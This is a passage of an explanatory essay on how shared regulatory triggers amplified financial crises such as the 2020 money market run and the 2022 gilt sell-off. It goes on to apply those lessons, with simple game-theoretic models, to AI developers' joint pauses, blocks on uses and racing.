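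The run stopped after 23 March, when the Federal Reserve began lending to banks that bought assets from the funds. This let funds raise cash without running down their liquid assets. Average daily flows at institutional prime funds improved by about 1.5 percentage points, and improved most at funds with the fewest liquid assets. Offshore funds that held similar assets but couldn't use the programme recovered more slowly.

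### Margin calls in March 2020

The same turmoil led to very large demands for margin. Many trades in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, go through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and pays one if the other defaults. It collects two kinds of margin. Variation margin covers losses that have already happened. The side that lost money pays it, and the clearing house passes it to the side that gained. Initial margin is a deposit that the clearing house holds against future losses. Clearing houses usually set it with value-at-risk or a similar measure, so it tends to rise with volatility.

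The fullest account is the 2022 *Review of margining practices*, for which three international groups of financial authorities (the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO) surveyed clearing houses, the firms that deal with them, those firms' clients and national regulators. Daily calls for variation margin rose from around $25 billion in January and February 2020 to a peak of $140 billion. Initial margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion over March. Firms deposited another $115 billion beyond what the clearing houses required, so total deposits grew by about 40%. The futures industry association FIA found that initial margin on some benchmark contracts more than doubled in the first quarter.

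Most of the increase in initial margin came from higher volatility and the way the clearing houses' models reacted to it, rather than from traders taking larger positions. The authorities asked clearing houses to recalculate initial margin as if everyone had kept the positions they held at the beginning of March, and it rose by a similar amount.

Many trades that don't go through a clearing house use a standard formula for initial margin that responds little to current volatility. The markets for these trades were about as turbulent as those for cleared trades, but the initial margin for a given set of positions stayed fairly stable.

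That stability also left traders less protected against losses. In February, losses exceeded the initial margin on these trades less than 1% of the time, by an average of less than $5 million. In March, they exceeded it more than 5% of the time, by an average of over $100 million. If a trader had defaulted on one of those days, the other side could have been badly short of money. A formula that reacts slowly spares traders a sudden demand for cash, but the margin covers their losses only if it is high enough to begin with.

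The effect of the margin calls on the wider market is much less certain. The Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO found that clients generally avoided fire sales, partly because central banks intervened. More than half of the clients surveyed said they did not need more cash for trades that went through clearing houses. Others struggled, and the share of clients who found margin calls completely unpredictable rose from 14% in February to 26% in March.

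The review also found that firms appear to have spread the stress by trying to raise cash at the same time. It didn't estimate how much of this came from margin calls, and many firms needed cash for other reasons, such as paying investors who wanted their money back.

The Bank of England concluded that margin calls contributed to a "dash for cash" because some firms had too little cash to meet them, as reported in Markets Media's *Market discusses CCP margin levels*. CCP12 (2021), an association of clearing houses, argued that its members had provided safety and stability to their markets. The two views are compatible because margin protected traders from each other's defaults, as the Bank also acknowledged, but did so by taking cash from firms when cash was scarce.

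### Forced sales of British government bonds

In September 2022, there was a fire sale of gilts (British government bonds). Many UK pension schemes had promised fixed payments decades into the future. When interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to cover those payments. To protect against this, schemes owned long-term gilts, which gain value as rates fall. Many did so through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more gilts than the schemes' contributions would pay for.

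The signal in this case was an LDI fund's leverage, which rose when gilt prices fell. Lenders could then demand more collateral, and the funds' own rules usually required equity of at least 5% to 10% of assets. A fund short of collateral or equity had to get more money from its pension schemes or sell gilts, and selling could start the same spiral as in the ten-bank example.

On 23 September the UK government announced large tax cuts in its "mini-budget". Interest rates on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in four days. A rise of that size lowers the price of a 20-year gilt by roughly 20%. LDI funds had about £300 billion of assets, and their overall leverage rose from 1.9 at the start of September to a peak of about 2.8. They sold £25.3 billion of gilts by the end of October. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (Pinter, 2023) found that firms with larger loans and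 derivative positions before the crisis sold more, as one would expect if leverage drove the sales.

The mini-budget would have lowered gilt prices even without forced sales. To separate the effect of the sales from that of the mini-budget, *Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) compared gilts of similar maturity that traded in the same hour. The mini-budget should have affected these gilts equally, but LDI funds owned far more of some than of others. At the start of September, the funds held about 43% of the gilts in the most exposed third of the market and about 3% in the least exposed third.

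Prices in the two groups moved together until the mini-budget. By 27 September, the gilts that LDI funds held heavily were 6.87% cheaper relative to the others. The gap disappeared when the Bank of England first intervened on 28 September, with a programme of purchases that *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) describes as temporary and targeted. It then reopened, reached 7.77% on 11 October, and was gone by the end of the month. If the funds had sold because they knew something bad about those gilts, the prices would have stayed low.

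The 6.87% figure is probably an underestimate, because the forced sales likely lowered the price of the comparison gilts too. A cruder comparison that ignores maturity gives 16.7%, which is probably too high because LDI funds owned more long-term gilts and the mini-budget hit those harder. Using the lower figure, Pinter and colleagues attribute at least half of the fall in long-term gilt prices to LDI funds, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The funds might have done more damage if the Bank's purchases had not cut the episode short.

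The pension schemes had plenty of money to rescue their LDI funds, whose debts never exceeded 15% to 20% of the combined assets of the funds and the schemes. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (2024), a shorter account by the same researchers, uses an example to explain why this money didn't help.

Suppose a scheme has £100 and wants to own £150 of gilts. If it borrows the other £50 itself and gilt prices fall by 20%, it has £120 of gilts to cover a £50 debt, and it doesn't need to do anything. Now suppose it keeps £70 and puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 to buy the gilts. After the same fall, the fund has £120 of gilts and £120 of debt, so its equity is gone, although the scheme still has £70 it could use to rescue the fund.

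Moving that money took time, often because a scheme's trustees had to approve it. The problem was worst for pooled funds, in which many smaller schemes invest together and each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Pooled funds sold about 13 percentage points more of their gilts than funds with a single investor. Life insurers owned similar assets but held the debt on their own balance sheets and came under much less stress.

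Buyers were also slow to arrive. Hedge funds had profited from the fall in gilt prices and could have bought earlier, but over the two weeks after the mini-budget, they made 44% of their purchases in the few hours before the Bank announced its programme. Pinter and colleagues suspect that they were waiting for the lowest price, but treat this evidence as indicative.

People also disagree about how serious the crisis was. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank, told MPs that the gilt market could have broken down. Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that several industry experts rejected the idea that pension funds might have collapsed on a large scale. A market breakdown and a collapse of pension funds are separate dangers. Higher interest rates improved the schemes' long-term finances by reducing the value of what they owed, but the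 schemes' funds could still have caused the market to break down by selling.

### How strong is the evidence in each case?

The table ranks the cases by how well the evidence shows that the trigger did harm beyond that of the original shock.

| Rank | Case | What researchers compared | Can they separate the trigger from the shock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | German bank lending | Loans with risk-based and fixed charges at the same banks | Yes, for the cut in lending |
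| 2 | Gilt sales | Similar gilts that LDI funds held heavily or lightly | Yes, for the effect of the sales on prices; the link from leverage limits to sales is an inference |
| 3 | Money market funds | Funds at different distances from the 30% line, in 2020 and 2008 | Mostly, for the speed of withdrawals; no, for the size of the run |
| 4 | Circuit breakers | Trading at different distances from the threshold | Only weakly, and studies conflict |
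| 5 | Margin calls | Actual and fixed positions; trades inside and outside clearing houses | Yes, for the size of the calls; no, for their effect on markets |

The order of the top two studies is debatable. The German study comes first because it compares loans under the rule with loans outside it, at the same banks and at the same time. The gilt study has no comparison group, since LDI funds in general had to limit their leverage. But it covers more of the feedback loop, because it measures how much one group's forced selling lowered the price of assets that others held.

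Margin calls come last because nobody has measured how far they pushed down any asset's price, and the authorities' own review found that most firms coped. Researchers do know a good deal about why the calls grew. The circuit breaker studies did test directly for the harmful behaviour, a rush to sell before the halt, but they reached different conclusions about whether it happened in March 2020.

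## How did finance change its rules, and at what cost?

Regulators kept most of these triggers after the crises. They usually made firms hold more money in calm times, so that fewer would have to sell assets or stop lending when a trigger fired. They also redesigned some triggers and, at least once, switched a rule off.

### The countercyclical capital buffer

A capital buffer is extra capital that a bank builds up in good times and may use in bad ones. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a countercyclical version. National authorities raise the required buffer when lending grows dangerously fast, then release it in a downturn, when other capital rules tend to tighten.

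The standard guide is the credit-to-GDP gap. An authority divides the total borrowing of households and firms by GDP, then subtracts the long-run trend of that ratio. If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the suggested buffer is zero. Above that, it rises in a straight line to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets (a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones) at a gap of 10 points. This is a graduated trigger, because the response grows with the signal. For example, if borrowing is 160% of GDP and the trend is 154%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25%.

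The authority can depart from the guide. Under guided discretion, a public indicator sets the starting point, and officials decide on the response and explain it. They need this freedom because the gap can be badly misleading in a recession. If GDP falls by 10% while borrowing stays the same, the ratio jumps from 160% to about 178%. The trend barely moves, so the guide points to the maximum buffer during the recession.

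Banks usually get up to a year to meet an increase in their buffer requirement, but a cut takes effect immediately. A bank that draws on its buffer can keep lending, but it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

In March 2020, the Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero and cancelled a planned rise to 2%. It estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. The government began guaranteeing business loans soon afterwards, so it is hard to tell how much the release contributed to lending. Many other countries had almost nothing to release. In the euro area, countercyclical buffers were only about 0.1% of risk-weighted assets.

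Authorities have since started to build the buffer earlier. At least 17 jurisdictions have adopted or are adopting a "positive neutral" rate, which is above zero even when risks are neither high nor low, according to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024). Their target rates range from 0.5% to 2%. The main argument is that some shocks are unrelated to lending. The Bank of England released its buffer after the 2016 vote to leave the EU and again in the pandemic, and credit data could not have predicted either event. Hong Kong had to change its law in 2023 because the old version allowed a buffer only when credit growth was excessive.

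The choice of rate is partly a judgement about how bad the next crisis will be. The Dutch central bank set its rate in proportion to the €12 billion of peak losses that Dutch banks accumulated between 2007 and 2016. It also wanted a buffer large enough to release in stages. In some countries the new rate raises the total buffer at the height of a boom, while in others banks reach the same total sooner. European authorities expect no increase at the peak, according to Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers*, a summary of the January 2025 joint report by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board.

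Some recent evidence suggests that releasing capital helps the wider economy. In *Macroprudential Policy and Downside Risk*, Czofa, Szendrei and Varga (2026) studied Hungary with a statistical model that treats calm and stressed periods separately. In stressed periods, a cut in regulatory capital raised GDP growth for about 20 months. In calm periods, building up capital cost the economy almost nothing. The effect on lending depended more on the details of the model, which is a problem because a release is supposed to work mainly by supporting loans. Czofa and Varga work at Hungary's central bank, which sets the capital buffer.

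### Spain's dynamic provisions

Spain had tried a similar idea ten years earlier with provisions, the money banks set aside to cover losses on their loans. Banks traditionally set aside most of this money once loans had started to go bad, so provisions were low in a boom, when banks were making many of the loans that would later fail. From July 2000, the Bank of Spain made banks set money aside before they could identify any particular bad loan.

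Trucharte and Saurina, in *Spanish Dynamic Provisions*, give a simplified version of the formula:

payment into the fund = α × growth in loans + (β × total loans − specific provisions)

Specific provisions are the amounts banks set aside in a given year for loans already identified as bad. The Bank of Spain based β on the average rate of specific provisions over the last credit cycle, and α adds a charge on new lending. For medium-risk loans, such as those to small firms, α was 1.8% and β was 0.65%.

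Suppose a bank's stock of these loans grows by €10 billion to €100 billion in a good year, and it needs €0.2 billion of specific provisions. It pays €0.63 billion into the fund. In a bad year, its loans shrink by €5 billion to €95 billion, and specific provisions reach €2 billion. The formula now gives about −€1.5 billion, so the bank can withdraw that amount without anyone announcing a crisis, provided the fund holds enough.

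The table, from Trucharte and Saurina's figures, shows the fund filling up and then emptying.

| End of year | Loans subject to a charge (€ billion) | Dynamic fund (€ billion) | Specific provisions (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 541 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 2004 | 974 | 14.9 | 3.9 |
| 2007 | 1,730 | 25.8 | 7.1 |
| 2009 | 1,682 | 10.4 | 38.6 |
| 2012 | 1,300 | 3.3 | 120.4 |

*Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence that the fund helped. The charge depended on the kinds of loans each bank made, so buffers varied across banks. The researchers could then compare how much banks with larger and smaller buffers lent to the same firm. In the crisis, an extra percentage point of buffer led to 9 percentage points more credit for firms. Employment at those firms was 6 points higher, and their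 chance of survival was 1 point higher.

The study compared different banks' loans to the same firm, so its results can't be explained by banks with larger buffers having healthier customers. Regulators hadn't assigned the buffers at random, so the banks could still have differed in other ways, but the study controlled for many of their characteristics.

The fund did much less to restrain the boom. Loans subject to the charge more than tripled between 2000 and 2007. *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (2012), an earlier version of the study, found that banks that had to save more cut their lending, but their customers replaced the credit from other sources within three quarters. After 2008, firms that lost credit from one bank mostly couldn't replace it.

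The fund was also too small. Between 2007 and 2012, banks used €22.5 billion of it, while the stock of specific provisions rose by €113 billion. The Bank of Spain later conceded in a report that the provisions had been too low for all banks to cope with their losses, according to Central Banking's *Bank of Spain was one of toughest pre-crisis regulators, report argues*. Fernández de Lis and García-Herrero (2013) ask whether the fault lay in the rule's design or in how the authorities applied it.

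The design was at least partly to blame, because the rule capped the fund. The authorities lowered the cap in 2005, when they adapted the rule to international accounting standards. From 2004 to 2007, the fund was within 8% of the cap, so banks couldn't have saved much more under the rule even if the boom had continued. But doubling the cap would still have allowed a fund of only about €56 billion, half the later rise in specific provisions.

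Paying into the fund also cost banks between 15% and 20% of their profits before provisions in the boom years. But Trucharte and Saurina, who worked at the Bank of Spain, estimate that the fund saved taxpayers about €7 billion on rescuing the weakest banks.

### Steadier margin

Clearing houses face a similar choice between collecting money in advance and demanding it in a crisis. A margin floor limits how low initial margin can fall in calm markets, usually by requiring at least the amount implied by a much longer history. A stressed-period weight ensures that the clearing house's model always includes some data from past crises.

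Suppose a clearing house would require margin of 1% of a position's value in a calm market and 4% in a turbulent one. If it gives a 25% weight to a past crisis in which the right figure was also 4%, it requires 1.75% in calm times (three-quarters of 1% plus a quarter of 4%). When turbulence returns, margin rises to 4%, a little more than doubling instead of quadrupling, but traders have to post 75% more margin in every calm year.

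EU rules have required clearing houses to use at least one such measure since 2013. A clearing house can give stressed periods a weight of at least 25% when it calculates margin, set a margin floor based on ten years of data, or collect 25% extra margin that it can run down when requirements rise sharply. Margins at European clearing houses still rose steeply in March 2020, so these measures don't prevent large margin calls, though they may have made them smaller.

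The latest international reforms focus more on warning traders about margin calls. In January 2025, the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO published ten proposals, including tools that would let firms simulate how much margin they might have to post in a stressed market. A firm that can predict a margin call can set aside cash for it, but the call is just as large.

### Larger reserves for UK pension funds

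In March 2023, after the gilt crisis, the Bank of England recommended that liability-driven investment funds be able to survive a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points and still have what they need for everyday market movements. The UK's Pensions Regulator turned this into guidance for pension schemes. Ireland and Luxembourg, where most of the funds are based, made a 3-point standard binding in 2024.

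A rise of 2.5 points would lower the price of a typical long-term gilt by about 40%. That fall would wipe out a fund invested entirely in such gilts if its assets were more than 2.5 times its equity. Under the guidance, schemes should also have arrangements for sending more money quickly, which many lacked in 2022.

In January 2025, yields on 30-year gilts rose above their 2022 peak without another fire sale. This is encouraging, but yields rose more slowly than in 2022, which gave schemes more time to respond. The drawback of the standard is that schemes must either keep more money ready to support these funds, leaving less for investments with higher expected returns, or protect themselves less fully against changes in interest rates.

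### Removing the 30% line

American regulators took a different approach to money market funds. In *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023), the SEC accepted that the 30% line had probably encouraged investors to withdraw their money in March 2020. JP Morgan's asset managers had told the SEC that their clients regarded 30% as a "bright line". The line also seems to have made funds sell long-term assets in a bad market to avoid using up their liquid ones.

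The SEC removed funds' ability to suspend withdrawals under the rule and ended the link between fees and the 30% threshold. It also raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%, and of daily liquid assets from 10% to 25%.

Investors who leave in a crisis can still impose costs on those who stay, because the fund may have to sell assets at a loss to cover the withdrawals. The SEC first proposed swing pricing, which would have lowered the price that departing investors received. After many funds objected that this would be hard to operate, the SEC chose a fee instead. Institutional prime funds must now charge one when withdrawals exceed new investments by more than 5% of the fund's assets in a day, unless the cost of meeting the withdrawals is negligible. The board can also charge a fee at other times if it judges this to be in the fund's interest.

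The institutional prime fund sector shrank sharply after the reform. The SEC's *Money Market Fund Statistics* (2025) counted 36 of these funds in March 2024 and 14 that October, when the mandatory fee took effect, and the November 2025 edition still counted 14. ICI's *Sold Under False Pretenses* reports that their assets fell from $631 billion in June 2023 to $322 billion in October 2024. ICI represents the fund industry and opposed the fee, but the timing supports its view that the fee drove many funds out.

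Whether this was a bad outcome is less clear. Most of the money that left prime funds went to funds that hold government debt. In March 2020, those funds attracted cash while prime funds were losing it. A smaller prime sector can do less damage in a run, but it also provides less short-term credit to banks and companies.

The new rule still has thresholds. An investor who leaves the day before withdrawals pass 5% avoids the fee, so there is some reason to leave early. ICI warns that the fee could worsen a crisis. The danger is probably smaller than before, because a fee doesn't stop investors from withdrawing their money, and the SEC found that they feared suspensions more than fees. But funds must also publicly report large falls in liquidity, and investors could treat such a report as a new signal to leave.

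### Suspending a test

A regulator without time to redesign a rule can suspend it temporarily, as the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) did in 2001 with its resilience test for life insurers. The test required insurers to show that they could still keep their promises to customers after a further large fall in share prices. When share prices fell steeply after the attacks of 11 September, insurers close to failing the test had a reason to sell shares, which would have pushed prices down further.

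British share prices recovered over the following weeks. American shares recovered too, which British insurers' rules can't explain, so the suspension may have made little difference.

Unlike a buffer, a suspension costs nothing in calm times, but it removes a protection when customers may need it most. If an insurer is close to failure, forcing it to reduce its risks could be the right response. The FSA loosened the test again when share prices fell in 2002. Insurers that expect such help have less reason to prepare for the next fall.

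### Difficulties with the reforms

Banks may be unwilling to use their buffers even when the rules allow it, because they don't want to face limits on dividends or look weak to investors by being the first to dip below the usual level. The Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* suggests that they may be more willing to lend if an authority explicitly releases the buffer. A release lowers the requirement for every bank at once, so a bank can use the capital without falling below the required level. This is a major advantage of the countercyclical buffer over buffers that are always required.

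The opposite danger is that regulators relax rules too readily. Banks and investors pay for a buffer every year, but it helps only in a crisis, so there is steady pressure to reduce it. In December 2025, the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the core capital that banks need from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. It argued that banks had become less risky and that regulators now measured their risks better. In the same report, it warned that share prices looked stretched and that risks to the financial system had grown during the year. Both judgements could be right, but the Bank cut requirements while risks were rising, whereas the countercyclical buffer is meant to increase them at such times.

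Banks can also weaken a capital rule if it lets them use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A bank saves money if its model makes its loans look safe. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, found that German banks' models systematically underestimated how often borrowers would default. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk the models understated, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

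The Basel Committee responded in 2017 by agreeing on the output floor. A bank must calculate its risk-weighted assets with a standard formula as well as its own model, and the total it uses can't be less than 72.5% of the standard figure. If its model gives €50 billion and the formula gives €100 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion instead of €4 billion. The EU began to phase in the floor in January 2025, and the UK plans to start in January 2027.

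The floor can also make capital rules less procyclical. While the model's figure is below the floor, a rise in estimated default risk doesn't increase the bank's requirement, so the bank has less reason to cut lending. But a bank whose loans really are unusually safe must hold the extra capital too. Making its loans safer still wouldn't lower its requirement, so it may prefer riskier ones that pay more interest.

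### Choices in designing a trigger

Regulators first had to choose between automatic rules and discretion. *Dynamic provisioning* (2011), a set of slides by the Spanish bank BBVA, compares the two. A fixed rule resists lobbying and works better where people doubt that officials will keep their word, but somebody has to calibrate it correctly in advance. Discretion lets regulators adapt to circumstances, but they need to be capable and independent, and they may be tempted to break a promise when keeping it becomes painful.

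In practice, the automatic rules needed help from officials. Spain's formula released money without a decision from officials, but in late 2008 the Bank of Spain also cut the minimum size of the fund, from 33% to 10% of the estimated losses hidden in banks' loans, so that banks could use more of it. The Bank of England estimates that British banks would have needed a countercyclical buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The Basel guide stops at 2.5%, so following it would have left them with too small a buffer. It is unclear whether officials in 2007 would have been willing to require up to twice that amount.

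Regulators also have to choose whether to respond to a signal's level or to its distance from a trend. Debt of 160% of GDP may be normal in one country and alarming in another, so it makes sense to compare each country with its own past. But a long boom raises the trend, so dangerous borrowing gradually starts to look normal. After the boom ends, the high trend can also hide the start of the next boom. A positive neutral rate reduces this problem, because banks hold some buffer even when the gap from trend is small.

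Finally, a rule can trigger its whole response at a single threshold or scale the response gradually. The 30% rule for money market funds used a single threshold, which gave investors a reason to withdraw early. Under the credit-to-GDP guide, a small change in the gap changes the suggested buffer only slightly. Gradual scaling also reduces the effect of noisy data, since an error of half a point can't switch the whole response on or off.

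However, firms can still respond together when a rule has a slope instead of a threshold. German banks cut lending after 2008 under a rule with no single threshold. In the model by Aymanns and colleagues, the bank adjusts its borrowing smoothly as volatility changes. With roughly realistic settings, the model still produces a slow bubble followed by a crash every 10 to 15 years.

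## When does a shared response do harm rather than good?

Rules that make people respond together can make things better or worse. If one driver brakes in thick fog, the car behind may hit them, but if every driver slows down, they are all safer. But in a falling market, each bank that sells makes the others worse off.

The financial cases suggest four conditions under which a shared response amplifies the danger:

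1. Many actors read the same signal.
2. They make the same response.
3. That response worsens the signal, or the position of the other actors.
4. Nobody can absorb the effect.

All four held in the gilt crisis, when liability-driven investment funds sold together and few buyers appeared until the Bank of England stepped in. The evidence on German lending is less complete, because nobody has shown that the banks' cuts made more firms fail.

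AI developers could meet the first condition in several ways. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a proposal to adapt bank regulation to AI, Mehta (2026) lists links between developers, including similar model designs, overlapping training data, common cloud providers, shared evaluation suites and staff who move between companies. A jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, might therefore work on several companies' models before any of them has finished its review. Mehta concedes that nobody can yet measure these links the way regulators measure links between banks.

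### Strategic complements and externalities

Actions are strategic complements if each actor has more reason to take them when others do. Withdrawing money from a shaky bank is an example, since the last customers in the queue may get nothing. An externality is an effect of an actor's choice on others that the actor has no reason to consider. It can be negative, like pollution, or positive, like a vaccination that also protects the neighbours.

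Actors tend to move together when their actions are strategic complements, and externalities determine whether they help or hurt each other by doing so. In a fire sale, each sale lowers the price for everyone, which is a negative externality, and the lower price gives others more reason to sell. If the externality were positive, the same tendency could make everyone better off.

Complements can also increase risk before a crisis. De Nicolò, Favara and Ratnovski (2012), in *Externalities and Macroprudential Policy*, explain that banks may take the same risks because they expect a government to rescue them if many fail together.

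Dávila and Korinek show that amplification is neither necessary nor sufficient for fire sales to produce an inefficient result. For AI, this means that a shared response can be harmful without any feedback loop, and finding a loop does not establish that the response is harmful.

### Five shared responses

The table applies the four conditions to a fire sale and to four responses involving AI. The AI entries are judgements, because there is much less evidence about those responses than about fire sales.

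| Shared response | Same signal? | Same action? | Does it worsen the signal or others' position? | Can anyone absorb the effect? | Harmful amplification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire sale | Yes, falling prices | Yes, selling | Yes, prices fall further | Buyers with spare cash, or a central bank | Yes, if buyers are scarce |
| Joint pause in training | Yes, if developers use similar tests | Only if their commitments are firm | Usually the reverse for other developers that might pause | Users can keep using existing models | Unlikely, but benefits arrive later |
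| Joint block on one use of models | Yes, evidence of misuse | Yes | Perhaps, if legitimate users can't do protective work | Often, through other tools or exceptions for trusted users | Possible, but probably limited |
| Sudden withdrawal of a widely used model | Yes, customers lose the service together | Yes, they look for a replacement | Yes, if they overload the alternatives | Only if rivals have spare capacity | Likely if the model is large and hard to replace |
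| Joint lowering of safeguards | Yes, a rival's weaker safeguards | Yes | Yes, each step gives others a reason to follow | Outside defences may limit the harm | Yes |

A joint block could lead to more attacks, and then to more blocking, if it also stopped people from fixing the flaws that attackers use. Suppose several developers find that their models can exploit a certain kind of software flaw, and all of them refuse requests about it. Attackers lose some help, but so do the engineers who fix such flaws. If attackers then switch to a model without the block, successful attacks could rise, and developers might respond by blocking even more. They could probably prevent this by letting trusted engineers keep their access.

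When a model is suddenly withdrawn, customers rather than developers respond together. Suppose one model handles 40% of all requests, and its rivals have enough spare computing power to take on another 12%. The rivals can serve less than a third of the displaced requests, and their existing customers may get slower service if everyone tries to switch at once. If the withdrawn model had handled only 5%, the rivals could have absorbed all of its requests. De Nicolò and colleagues describe a similar pattern in banking, where close links between banks help spread out small shocks but amplify large ones.

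*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) lists a lack of substitutes among the main sources of systemic risk in finance, and warns that relying on a few AI providers can create single points of failure. Regulators can halt trading on an exchange, but *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) points out that switching off AI could cause more disruption because other systems may need it to function.

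Lowering safeguards is most like a fire sale in its incentives. A developer that weakens its safeguards to keep up with a rival exposes the public to more risk and puts pressure on the next developer to weaken its own. The damage may also last longer than in a fire sale, since the prices of heavily sold gilts recovered within weeks but a deadly attack cannot be undone. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) includes irreversible harm among its criteria for systemic risk from AI, and lists synchronised failures across several models as one form that risk could take.

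### A pause with two developers

A joint pause can reverse whether one developer's response helps or harms others. Suppose developers A and B both learn that their models have crossed a capability threshold. Each can continue training or pause for six months to improve its safeguards.

Without any danger, each developer would earn 10 if both paused and 12 if both continued. If only one continued, it would earn 16 by taking customers from the other, which would earn 4.

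But continuing could cause a disaster that ends both developers' profits. The chance of disaster depends on the most advanced model, so it is the same whether one developer continues or both do. If that chance is 50%, each developer can expect half the profits above unless both pause.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **A continues** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

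If B continues, A loses 4 by pausing, because it gets 2 instead of 6. If B pauses, A gains 2 by pausing as well, because it gets 10 instead of 8. B's pause therefore increases A's incentive to pause, so the two pauses are strategic complements.

B's pause also raises A's payoff, from 2 to 10 if A pauses and from 6 to 8 if A continues. Each developer that pauses here therefore helps its rival, unlike a seller in a fire sale, who harms the other sellers.

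If both developers are pausing, or both are continuing, neither wants to change course alone. The outcome depends on what they expect of each other. A expects to do better by pausing only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pause. A shared trigger could give both developers that confidence, provided each believes the other will obey it.

The result depends on how likely the disaster is.

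| Chance of disaster | Cost to A of pausing if B continues | Cost to A of pausing if B pauses | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.4 | Both continue, and earn more than if both paused |
| 25% | 6 | 2 | Both continue, although both would do better by pausing |
| 50% | 4 | −2 (a gain) | Both pause or both continue, depending on their expectations |

In every row, one developer's pause reduces what the other would lose by pausing, but only in the last row does it reduce that loss enough that neither needs a further incentive. At 25%, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer a joint pause. A trigger would work only if a developer that broke it faced a penalty of more than 2.

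*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind and disputes it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. It also cautions against relying much on the exact numbers in its payoff tables, as opposed to their order, and the same applies to the invented numbers here.

### What more detailed models find

The level of risk also matters in more detailed models. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives two developers a payoff of 59 each if both always act safely and 68 each if both always act unsafely. If only one acts unsafely, it gets 121.6 and the safe one gets 5.4. Developers that act unsafely also risk a disaster in which they get nothing. If developers must choose between always acting safely and always acting unsafely, only unsafe behaviour is stable when the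 maximum chance of disaster is below about 51.5%, and only safe behaviour is stable when it is above 92.1%. Between those levels, either can be stable.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance until each decides to stop for good. When the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, both will have stopped by the time the risk of going further matches the proportional gain in profit. For example, a month of progress that would raise all later profits by 3% isn't worth a 4% chance of disaster. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may continue forever, which in the model eventually makes disaster certain.

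Better monitoring doesn't always help. If two companies each have only moderate trust that the other is rational, faster detection can tempt both to wait for the other to stop first. Speeding up detection further can remove this temptation.

A second model lets companies slow down and speed up again. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a constant speed, and the companies risk disaster only when their models get ahead of it. Pacing means keeping in step with safety research. The model has two cutoffs:

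- Companies that start level with safety research can keep pacing together only if the disaster rate is at least (1 − g) × (α − β).
- Racing at full speed stops being a stable strategy if the disaster rate is above (1 − g) × α.

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The disaster rate is an effective average over a race that starts level with safety research.

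If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A disaster rate of 0.9 falls between them, so either pacing or racing can last. In one example at that rate, a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival keeps racing. The first company ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, so companies can sustain pacing at lower levels of risk.

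The companies in this model can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other breaks the arrangement. In practice, a false alarm about cheating could start the race that the threat was meant to prevent. Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that keeps its best models internal can build a larger lead before its rival finds out.

Company leaders' statements are broadly consistent with these models. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development, and the leaders of three rival companies endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's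 most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). That is weak evidence, since endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

### How a joint pause could still do harm

A developer outside the arrangement could undo the benefit. If a third developer with an equally advanced model continues, the 50% risk remains even when A and B pause. A and B then get at most 5 each by pausing, while either could get 8 by continuing, so their pause is no longer stable. Amodei accepts a version of this limit, warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their current lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead, and therefore probably requires an international agreement.

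Developers may also act before the trigger fires. Mehta warns that if stricter rules begin only at a capability milestone, companies may race to cross it sooner or conceal their progress. This resembles the magnet effect that some economists suspect circuit breakers have. It could make a trigger procyclical even if the pause itself worked well.

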